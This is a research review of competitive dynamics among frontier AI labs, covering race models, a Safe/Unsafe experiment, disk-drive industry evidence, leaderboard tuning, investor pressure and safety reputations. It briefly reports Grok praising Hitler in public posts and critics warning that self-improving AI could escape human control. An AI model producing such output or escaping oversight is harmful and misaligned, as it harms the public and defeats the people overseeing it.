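### Racing for a prize

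In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) considers three labs trying to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on developing more capable models, and a lab that spends half gets there in 18 months. Gan takes the 18-month figure, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

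A lab that survives has a business worth *B*, and one of the labs also wins a prize Π, which represents commercial leadership. Each month that a lab arrives before a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival to the prize by *e*^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, which gives a lab a 55% chance of winning if it arrives a year before two rivals that arrive at the same time.

Now suppose that a lab could delay its arrival by one more month. The delay gives safety research more time and reduces the hazard from the lab's own work by *V*. Each of the *N* labs contributes 1/*N* of the industry's total hazard, so the total falls by only *V*/*N*. In exchange, the lab loses *r*, the ordinary cost of getting its money a month later, and some of its chance at the prize. If that chance is *p*, the second loss, as a proportion of everything the lab expects to get, is

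κ × Π*p*(1 − *p*) / (*B* + Π*p*)

For equal labs, *p* is 1/*N*, and this comes to κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of what the whole industry is worth. Setting the benefit against the two losses and multiplying by *N* shows that a lab accepts the delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle. With three labs, *r* at 0.25% a month and π at one half, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience contributes 0.25 percentage points. Each lab counts only its own third of the hazard, which adds 0.5 points, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5.

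A rule that set one speed for all the labs would remove most of this. No lab would lose ground to a rival, and the labs together would take the whole hazard into account, so the hurdle would be only 0.25%. They would take 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would be 6% instead of 75%.

Gan chose κ so that the three labs would spend half their compute on research, as the scenario assumes. The 7.5 points therefore show how much the contest would have to matter to explain labs racing that fast, and don't measure how fierce the competition is.

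Adding competitors raises the hurdle, from 5.0% with two labs to 10.6% with four. The share of compute that labs spend on research would rise from 11% to 95%, the most the model allows. If each new lab also adds its own risk, individual labs may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) get a similar result. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was still competing, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

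### How rivals respond to one lab's restraint

If one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to the same article. In Gan's analysis, the competitors' response depends on the size of the prize.

When one lab slows down, its rivals' chances of winning rise. As a rival's chance rises from a third towards a half, extra speed shifts its odds more, which gives it a reason to speed up. It also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to slow down. For a small change among *N* equal labs, rivals slow down only if the prize Π is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, and speed up if it is less. With two labs, any prize is large enough to make the rival slow down. With three, the prize must be more than three times *B*, and with four, more than eight times.

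In Gan's main example, three labs all start at 50% research and a 75% risk of catastrophe. The prize is exactly three times *B*, so if one lab slows down slightly, the other two don't respond. They respond somewhat if it slows down drastically, because that raises their chances of winning well above a third.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if a rule binds all three | Part of the rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
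|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Under Gan's formula for arrival dates, the rivals' cut from 50% to 35% delays them by only about two months. Research has diminishing returns to compute, and compute doubles every six months, so a lab can use a noticeably smaller share of its compute and still arrive at nearly the same time.

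Most of the fall in risk comes from the lab that holds back. Gan assumes that each lab creates a third of the hazard, so a lab that nearly stops removes most of its third. That alone lowers the risk from 75% to about 61%, and the rivals' response lowers it only a little further, to 57%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable AI in existence, so if one of two equally advanced firms stopped, the risk would not fall unless the other also slowed. Gan's assumption suits accidents that could happen in any lab's training run, while Fudenberg and Koh's suits dangers that appear when AI reaches a new level of capability. For dangers of that second kind, the effect of a unilateral slowdown depends much more on how rivals respond.

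Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but didn't agree to limit their speed. The accord doesn't change the reward for arriving early, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. If it led every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75% and finish about two months sooner. The risk would still fall, to 54%, but the same safety spending combined with a common limit on speed would lower it to 4%.

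If audits made safety research more productive instead, the labs would again race faster, which would offset 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

Gan's model probably exaggerates the speedup. Its labs can use 25% of their compute for safety and 75% for research, leaving none for customers, because their payoffs don't include income from customers. No real company could afford to do that. But the argument that audits don't remove the reward for being early doesn't depend on leaving out that income.

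### Guessed risks and unequal labs

All these results depend on the risk of catastrophe, which nobody knows. When Gan lowers it from 75% to 25%, the three labs' hurdle drops from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and a common rule cuts the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce labs that spend half their compute on research, because they would spend more than that even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but argues that the risk during a full-speed race should be higher than such general estimates.

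In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms agree about the danger, so the model leaves out races that continue because labs disagree about it. The firms also care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace themselves more readily if they also cared about the harm to society.

Gan's model assumes identical labs, which seriously limits its use for predicting how followers would respond. Gan applies the formula for the prize only to equal labs, but it also works for unequal ones. If the prize is three times *B* and a rival slows slightly, a lab with less than a one-in-three chance of winning speeds up, while a lab with a better chance slows down.

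If two leaders are level and a follower is six months behind, then with κ at 0.075, each leader has about a 38% chance of the prize and the follower 24%. If one leader drops out, the follower's incentive to move faster rises by about 3%, while the remaining leader's falls by about 24%. On these assumptions, the remaining leader would slow down and the follower would carry on much as before. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that a follower races until it catches up, although the two models work differently.

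Large firms with other priorities would have a large *B*, because most of their value doesn't depend on winning. Under the formula, they have less reason to race. None of these models includes the option of licensing a rival's AI instead of building one, so they are of little use in predicting that choice.

### Followers that depend on the leader

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower can move at full speed whatever the leader does. In the main version of Gan's model, the three labs learn nothing from one another. But a follower that copies the leader would lose some speed when the leader slowed.

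This could reverse the result of Fudenberg and Koh's example. If the follower's speed drops by more than 10% while the leader is moving at the speed of safety research, the leader does better by waiting than by racing, even if the follower never chooses to slow down. Because the follower depends on the leader, the leader gets part of the benefit it would have had if the follower had chosen to slow down.

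Copying can also weaken labs' incentive to race. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the speed a common rule would set. In practice, copying takes time and is incomplete, so a lab that makes a discovery still gains a head start.

Gan includes copying in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of two countries. The follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, with 81% of the follower's initial progress coming from the leader. Gan takes the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and works backwards to the 81%, so neither number is a measurement. The more informative result is that a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, a case closer to the situation of Meta and xAI than to that of the Chinese labs.

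Some restrictions on the leader can even raise total risk. For example, a monthly risk ceiling mostly slows the leader late in the process, when its models are already very capable, so a racing follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage.

A mutual pause becomes harder to maintain over time because both sides keep adding chips. After 24 months, a follower that cheated could catch up in under six months instead of 12, leaving the other side less time to respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, after about 19 months this monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last nearly 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the pause wouldn't be worth starting.

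### Reputation, staff and the cost of pausing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a paused firm keeps its capability and can return to full speed at any time, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it can never resume. Real labs are somewhere in between, since a lab that pauses might lose researchers, investors or experience but still be able to resume. Labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole race, so they can't slow down for a few months to see who follows.

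None of the models includes researchers who leave for a faster lab, or who join a slower one because they approve of its caution. The models also leave out any separate benefit a lab might get from a reputation for safety or from being able to say that it has the best model. Small effects of this kind could change the outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that waits for a follower that never slows loses only about 1.5% of its value, so a modest gain in reputation would make up for the loss. But if pausing led staff to leave and this reduced the leader's value by a tenth, the leader would race even if it knew that the follower would cooperate.

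## Do competitors who trail push harder in practice?

In other industries, companies that trail often push harder than the leader, but mostly when they are close enough to have a real chance of passing it. The one experiment that closely resembles an AI race suggests that how hard a competitor pushes depends more on its rival's latest move than on whether it is behind.

### An experiment with a safe option and a fast one

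In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. The players had an average age of 28, and 44% were South African. Each player ran a company that raced one other company for "technological supremacy".

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody knew in advance when it would end. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If the players tied, they split the 100 points.

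Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

In that group, players who made the same choice in every round could expect these points:

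| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player always Safe** | 59 | 5 |
| **Player always Unsafe** | 49 | 27 |

A player limited to these two strategies does best by matching the rival, but players could also mix Safe and Unsafe rounds. Against a rival who always played Safe, playing Unsafe in one of the nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize, at a risk of about 7%. This would earn about 103 points on average, so players had a strong incentive to get slightly ahead.

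From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time in each of the other groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The findings about rivals and position are less secure because they come from unplanned analyses.

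Players did respond to restraint, but they still chose Unsafe almost half the time after a rival had chosen Safe. The odds of choosing Unsafe were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. The higher figure corresponds to a rise from roughly 46% to 67%. The game is based on a model in Han, Pereira and colleagues' *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), where adding players who copy their rival's last move doesn't make the race any safer.

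Being behind had a smaller and less certain effect than the rival's last move. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. A player would have to be about two steps behind for the effects to be equal. It takes four rounds of one player choosing Unsafe and the other Safe to open a gap that large.

The evidence for the effect of position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is only just statistically significant, and it isn't significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The effect of position is also hard to isolate because players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals,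 so those in front tended to be the risk-takers.

The size of the response to rivals is uncertain too. In another analysis, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, a rival's Unsafe move raises the odds that a player who just chose Safe will switch to Unsafe by only about a third. Being one step behind has about the same effect, and neither effect is statistically significant. But two players who copy each other will also end up with a shared tendency towards Safe or Unsafe, so using separate baselines may remove some of the response to rivals from the estimate.

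Both findings are mildly encouraging for a leader that slows down. The follower sees restraint and has less ground to make up, and each of these should make it somewhat more cautious. Trouble may start once the follower passes the leader, because the former leader is then behind a rival that didn't fully match its restraint.

### Why a challenger may have more to gain

Economists have studied technological races for decades, though mostly races that posed no danger of catastrophe. One of their central arguments is that a successful company has less to gain from an innovation because it already earns money from what the innovation would replace. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of this research, calls this the replacement effect.

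Suppose the leader earns 10 a year from its product and a challenger earns nothing. A new invention would make that product worthless and earn its owner 12 a year. The leader would gain only 2 a year by inventing it, while the challenger would gain 12.

But the leader also has something to lose. If the old product could still compete, a successful challenger might earn 7 and leave the leader with 3. When somebody is certain to make the invention, the leader earns 12 by making it first and 3 otherwise. That difference of 9 is more than the challenger's 7. Gilbert and Newbery used this reasoning in 1982 to argue that leaders would innovate first to keep challengers out.

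Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reached the opposite conclusion by treating the invention as uncertain. The leader keeps earning its 10 a year until somebody succeeds, so faster research ends that income sooner. The challenger has no such income to protect, so in Reinganum's model the leader invests less than the challenger and is less likely to make the invention. The argument is strongest when the invention is radical enough to wipe out the old product.

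Some of the best evidence comes from disk drive makers, which competed to fit more data into less space and released new generations quickly enough to show who kept up. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) used data on these companies to test whether a firm's position in the race helped explain its decision to innovate. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's model predicts. Lerner accounted for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance, and firms entering or leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many new entrants, which fits the idea that rivalry caused it.

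*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2013), a later study of the same industry, estimates the size of the replacement effect using annual industry reports on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Across several generations of drives, only about half of the established firms ever moved to the next, smaller size, and those that did moved about two years later than new entrants. Igami modeled the firms' decisions and simulated what would have happened if established firms had ignored the damage to their existing sales. That damage explained at least 51% of their delay, even though innovation cost them less than it cost the entrants.

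AI labs also replace their own products, since a new model takes customers from the previous one. A leader that pauses gives up only the extra income a better model would bring, at least until somebody overtakes it, while a follower that pauses also gives up the chance to take the leader's customers. On this evidence, the follower should be harder to persuade to pause.

### When followers give up

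A follower that is too far behind may not think the race is worth running. In Harris and Vickers' *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), two firms race towards a prize without knowing how much progress their research will bring. The leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro found the same in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), where the race has two stages and both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

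*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* models a race in which a follower competes only if it has some hope of jumping ahead and becoming the favourite. Otherwise it drops out, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

A leader's pause could give trailing labs that hope. A lab that would have given up against a leader that kept advancing might stay in the race, or return to it, once the leader stops. And if effort rises as the gap closes, the follower should push hardest just before it catches up, so a weak response in the first months would be poor evidence of how hard it will push later.

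But these results depend on the models' assumptions about research. In Doraszelski's *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003), firms build up knowledge that keeps helping them. Under some conditions, the firm that is behind then works to catch up, as Lerner's disk-drive makers did. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites two other empirical studies, from 1995 and 2004, that found challengers trying to catch up.

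Laboratory experiments partly support the theory. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested Harris and Vickers' model and found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and that followers did not stop competing as the gap widened. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) did find that players made the most effort when they were tied. That result is less encouraging for a slowdown than the Safe and Unsafe experiment, because it suggests that letting a follower catch up makes the race more intense.

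The evidence from hard disk drives is also mixed. *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry* (Wu, 2011) groups firms by the capacity of their largest drives and compares how much they improved in the next quarter. Between 2005 and 2010, the leading firms improved more on average in all seven parts of the market. For desktop drives, they added 124 gigabytes a quarter, against 99 for the others. Wu measured improvement in gigabytes rather than percentages, which favours firms whose drives are already large. Still, the industry shrank from ten firms to three in about a decade, and industry experts told Wu that the firms that left had lagged technologically.

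### How much competition helps

A follower's gain from catching up also depends on how strong the competition is once it has caught up. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting each industry's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and used low profit margins as a sign of strong competition. As competition increased, innovation rose and then fell, peaking where profits were about 5% of sales.

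Their explanation is that competition affects tied and trailing firms differently. Firms that are level innovate to escape a price war. A firm that is behind has less reason to catch up if a price war is all that awaits it. In their model, the research efforts are

tied firm: *n* = √(*h*² + 2Δπ) − *h*

trailing firm: √(*h*² + *n*² + 2π) − *h* − *n*

Here π is the profit of a firm that is ahead, and *h* is the rate at which a trailing firm catches up by copying, without doing any research. Δ measures competition between tied firms, from ½, where they cooperate and split the profit a leader would earn, to 1, where competition leaves them no profit. If π is 0.5 and *h* is 0.2, increasing Δ from ½ to 1 raises a tied firm's effort from 0.53 to 0.82 and lowers a trailing firm's from 0.42 to 0.29.

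The British data support the overall curve better than they support this account of trailing firms. Aghion and colleagues measured innovation by industry, so they didn't directly observe whether it was the laggards that slowed. But they did find wider technological gaps between firms in more competitive industries, as the model predicts.

Fierce competition among the leading AI labs might therefore discourage a distant follower in normal times. It should discourage the follower less if the leaders have paused, because a follower that catches up can then take the lead without a long contest between equals.

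### What carries over to AI labs

The industrial evidence is most informative about the commercial side of a follower's decision. It gives good reason to expect a lab close behind the leaders to keep trying to catch up, and weaker reason to expect the same of a lab far behind. Meta and xAI fit the first description better than most Chinese labs do. But cheap copying can keep a distant lab competitive, and a chip shortage can hold back a lab that badly wants to go faster.

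A disk-drive maker's bad bet could ruin the company, but it couldn't destroy competitors and their customers. The industry's behaviour therefore doesn't show whether a follower that feared a shared disaster would slow down once it caught up with the leader, as some formal models of AI races predict.

In the experiment, only players who won or tied faced danger. Players could stay safe by falling behind, and choosing to lose could be sensible when the maximum risk was 90%. Being in second place would not protect a lab from a catastrophe that affected everyone, so it might respond to a rival's restraint quite differently from the players.

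Players also saw each other's choices, progress and risk after every round. Labs mostly can't, so a follower might not know that the leader had held back. The players were individuals competing for £2, with no investors to answer to and no way to talk to each other. Companies can negotiate, and may respond to restraint more deliberately than strangers in a short game, which could make them more or less likely to reciprocate.

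The industrial studies compare firms at different distances from a leader that was still competing. None observed a leader that deliberately slowed down and waited to see what its rivals would do, which is why the events of 2026 matter so much. Even in the experiment, a Safe player kept moving at two-thirds of the Unsafe speed, so the results apply more to a partial slowdown than to a pause.

Trailing competitors can push harder by innovating more, as Lerner's firms did, or by taking more risk, which was the only way the players in the experiment could go faster. An AI lab could do either, by spending more on research or by spending less time on safety tests. A follower that already uses all the chips and researchers it can get has little room to expand its research, so if it wants to speed up when a leader slows down, cutting safety tests may be the quickest way.

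## Does the wish to claim the best model speed followers up?

The wish to have the best model gives a follower a reason to catch up with a stalled leader and pass it by a small margin, but much less reason to go further. A follower can sometimes claim the best model by tuning one to the right test. Investors probably push a follower harder and for longer than this wish does, because they are paying for growth as well as rank. Criticism over safety might hold a follower back once it is in front, but so far it has had little visible effect on customers or investors.

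### What a stalled leader changes

Suppose a follower is three months behind and wants to catch up within six months. If the leader keeps its pace, the follower has to cover nine months of normal progress in six, so it must move one and a half times as fast as the leader. If the leader halves its speed, the follower only has to match the leader's old pace. If the leader stops, half that pace is enough.

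The title of best model therefore becomes much easier to win when a leader stops. That may bring back a follower that had given up on first place, but a follower that was already racing could slow down and still win. The pressure to hurry comes mainly from other followers. Meta and xAI were about equally far behind in the summer, and a leader that stopped would give them a fixed target to race each other to.

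A pause by the leaders would also ease the pressure on a follower. Normally, a lab three months behind has to make a month of progress every month just to keep the gap from growing. If the leaders stopped, it could pause too without looking any worse to customers and investors. But this is true only if every lab ahead of it stops. If Anthropic paused and OpenAI and Google didn't, customers would compare Meta's models with OpenAI's and Google's.

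A follower that takes the lead also takes on some of the criticism that the old leader attracted, because governments, journalists and campaigners focus on the most capable models. This matters little while the follower is behind. Once it has caught up, it has a reason to stay level rather than move ahead, because its model is already good enough to sell and another lab shares the blame.

| Effect of the leader stopping | While the follower is behind | Once the follower is level |
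|---|---|---|
| The title costs less | Keeps going, and hurries if another follower is close | Takes a small step ahead, then waits for a challenger |
| The target stands still | Can ease off | Can ease off unless another lab is advancing |
| The front attracts blame | Changes little | Stays level |

Whether the follower takes the small step ahead depends on how long it expects to keep the title. Suppose the title is worth 3 a month, blame for taking it reduces that by *b* a month, and the step costs 6 to develop. If active rivals would take the title back after six weeks, it brings in only 4.5, so the step isn't worth taking even if *b* is zero. If the rivals have stopped and the title lasts six months, it brings in 18, and the step is worth taking as long as *b* is below 2. These numbers are invented, but in general, the longer the follower expects the pause to last, the more blame is needed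 to deter it from passing the leaders.

The title of best model goes to the best one that people can test or buy. A leader that only delays releases gives up the title too, even if its unreleased model is better than anything the follower has.

### How long first place lasts

Artificial Analysis' general index gives a rough idea of how quickly the leading model changes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place in April 2026, according to labindex, an online directory of models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) lists two Claude models at the top in September. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports a newer Claude model at the top in October.

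| Date in 2026 | First place | Meta's best model |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (57) | Muse Spark (52), fourth |
| 2 September | Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5 | Muse Spark 1.3 (62), third |
| 13 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | Muse Wonder Full (56), joint second |

Scores fell between September and October, probably because Artificial Analysis rescaled the index, so ranks are a better guide than scores. The model ranked first in September held that place for at most about four months, because it came out after Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, and Opus 5.5 had displaced it by mid-October.

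Anthropic was in first place on both of the later dates because it kept replacing its own best model, which it couldn't do during a pause. Meta was a little under three months behind in September, so a paused Anthropic could expect to lose the title to Meta in about that time, unless OpenAI or Google took it sooner.

### What followers claim at launch

Meta's claims grew as its rank improved. *Introducing Muse Spark*, the company's launch post from April, presents the model as a first step towards "personal superintelligence". The claims about the model itself were more modest. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta described it as "small and fast by design" and said that one mode, which has several agents work on a problem in parallel, could compete with Google's Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's GPT Pro.

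By September, Meta was saying it had more or less caught up. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, called Muse Spark 1.3 "competitive" with Claude Fable 5.1 and "better than" GPT-5.6 Sol, and said it outperformed every current Chinese model (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). Artificial Analysis also ranked Muse Spark 1.3 above OpenAI's models, so his claims had some outside support.

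xAI has gone further. Elon Musk called Grok 4 the smartest AI in the world when it came out in July 2025. A year later, xAI was selling Grok 4.5 partly on price, as the title of Wheatley (2026), *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*, makes plain. In August it claimed frontier performance for Grok 4.6, at prices starting from $2 per million input tokens, iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026) reports.

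Musk then promoted a ranking in which Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place, described in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). That ranking covers tool use and multi-step tasks. On Artificial Analysis' general index, Grok 4.6 trailed Claude Fable 5. There are enough tests for most strong labs to be first at something. *Meta Sparks A Price War* shows that in July, Muse Spark 1.1 came sixth in a ranking based on users' votes but beat Claude Fable 5 on a test of software tool use.

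The Chinese labs choose similar rivals. DeepSeek presented R1 in January 2025 as comparable to OpenAI's o1. That November, Moonshot claimed state-of-the-art results for Kimi K2 Thinking on two tests, one of expert knowledge and one of web research, and compared it with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the Chinese labs also compete to have the best open-weight model. A pause by the American leaders wouldn't stop that contest, because the main contenders are Chinese.

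None of this proves that wanting to claim the best model makes any company develop faster. A company will compare a new model with the best-known ones whatever its reasons for building it. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Wang said Muse Spark 1.3 would help Meta build products such as personal agents. Meta would want such products even if nobody published rankings.

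The timing of releases would be better evidence. If followers release models in response to rivals' releases, a leader that stops releasing gives them one less reason to release their own. Axios notes that in the week Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also made major model announcements. How likely this is to be a coincidence depends on what counts as major. If four labs each make an announcement every seven weeks, which was about Meta's pace, and choose their weeks at random, all four will pick the same week once in 46 years on average. If each makes one every three weeks, it will happen about every year and a half. Even a real pattern might only mean that labs shift their announcement dates, not that they develop the next model any faster.

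### A title without the capability

In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that developers could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the same site, describes another way to rise in the rankings. The site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 private versions before the release of Llama 4. Every score contains some luck, so the best of ten scores will usually overstate the model's ability. In the study's simulations, testing ten versions raised the top score by about 100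 points. The researchers also submitted identical models to the real site and found that the copies could receive different ranks.

A hundred points is a lot in this kind of ranking. A model that is *d* points ahead of another should win a share of the votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 100-point lead over another model means winning 64% of the votes between the two. In July 2026, sixth-place Muse Spark 1.1 was 15 points behind Claude Fable 5, so Fable 5 would win about 52% of the votes between them. When the top models are this close, a little luck or tuning can decide which company can advertise first place.

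A follower that mainly wants to claim the best model can do so by tuning a model to please leaderboard voters, which is cheaper than a real advance and adds less danger. This is partly reassuring for a leader considering a pause. But such a claim could end the pause even if the follower hasn't overtaken the leader, because the leader's investors may not wait for a careful check. To find out whether it had really lost its lead, the leader would need private tests like the ones CAISI used on DeepSeek.

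### What investors are paying for

A fixed target eases the pressure on a follower only if investors judge the follower by its rank. Many investors care at least as much about growth. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Five days after trading began, the company was worth $1.5 trillion, about 40 times its sales over the previous year, according to CP24's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026).

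Investors who pay a price like that expect sales to rise steeply. If they eventually valued Anthropic at only ten times its sales, it would have to quadruple its sales just to maintain its valuation. That would take two years if sales doubled every year and nearly three and a half if they grew by half each year. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the broker StoneX, told Reuters that a slowdown in building data centres could slow Anthropic's development and so lower its future revenue and valuation.

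The followers face similar pressure. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold $85.7 billion of shares in June, and the price fell below the offer price within about a month. Its investors are buying into a rocket business as well as Grok, so they may care less about any one model. Meta has been spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, including over $14 billion in the deal that brought in Wang, and Wheatley writes that Muse Spark 1.3 might be the start of a return on that money. Chips lose value every month whether or not Anthropic is advancing, so a pause at other labs wouldn't make Meta's shareholders more patient. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI, so the stakes extend well beyond these companies.

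Investors who want growth don't necessarily want the best model, though. A follower that has matched a stalled leader can take the leader's customers by charging less. Meta and xAI were already competing on price in the summer, before they had fully caught up, and Anthropic has warned investors that cheap open-weight models could force it to lower its prices. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wonders whether being at the frontier will come to matter less than having a capable enough model at a reasonable price.

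If that happens, a follower could do better by matching the leader's model and cutting prices than by paying for the next advance. The leader would then lose income during its pause, even if nobody passed it. But a price war leaves everyone with thin profits, and a follower might then decide that a better model is the only way to charge more.

### Does a bad reputation for safety cost anything?

Anthropic's strategy assumes that a lab can also gain standing through safety. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson says the company wants "a race to the top on safety", in which labs compete to be careful. If customers and investors rewarded careful labs, a follower would have a reason to match a leader's pause and to avoid being the lab that broke it.

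xAI's experience in 2025 suggests that the penalty for carelessness is small. In July of that year, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called this irresponsible and reckless. Less than a week after the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, as it did for Anthropic and Google. Wired reported that another federal agency, the General Services Administration, had dropped Grok from a planned deal because of the posts. In September the same agency agreed to offer Grok across the government for 42 cents. The episode seems to have cost xAI a delay of a few months with one customer.

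A broader attack, this time on a leader, came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the MisAnthropic Statement, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also say that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public.

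Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the coalition rare. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some, including the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have ties to companies that compete with Anthropic. The organisers themselves also say that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and that in February it dropped its promise to pause even if no other lab did.

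Investors don't seem to have minded. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83, while more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic had already warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus.

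The price did fall below $83 on 24 November, but the statement is an unlikely cause because it had already been public for six days. Reuters linked the fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares and to worries about high valuations, while Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) says the immediate cause wasn't clear. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) notes that three brokers stayed positive about the company. Nobody can observe what the price would have been without the statement, so it may still have put off some buyers.

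The statement's effect on customers is harder to judge. A business that has built its software around Claude can't easily switch in a fortnight, so any effect would barely show in November's sales figures. The statement may matter more to researchers Anthropic wants to hire. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

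Critics mostly accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, so its experience is a limited guide to what a follower would face. A lab that has promised little is less open to that charge. If xAI took the lead from a paused Anthropic, critics could call xAI reckless, as they did in 2025, but they could hardly accuse it of betraying a founding mission. Anthropic might even look better by comparison, which would partly make up for losing first place. A follower that paused second would probably get less credit than the lab that paused first, so the hope of praise is a weak reason for a follower to pause.

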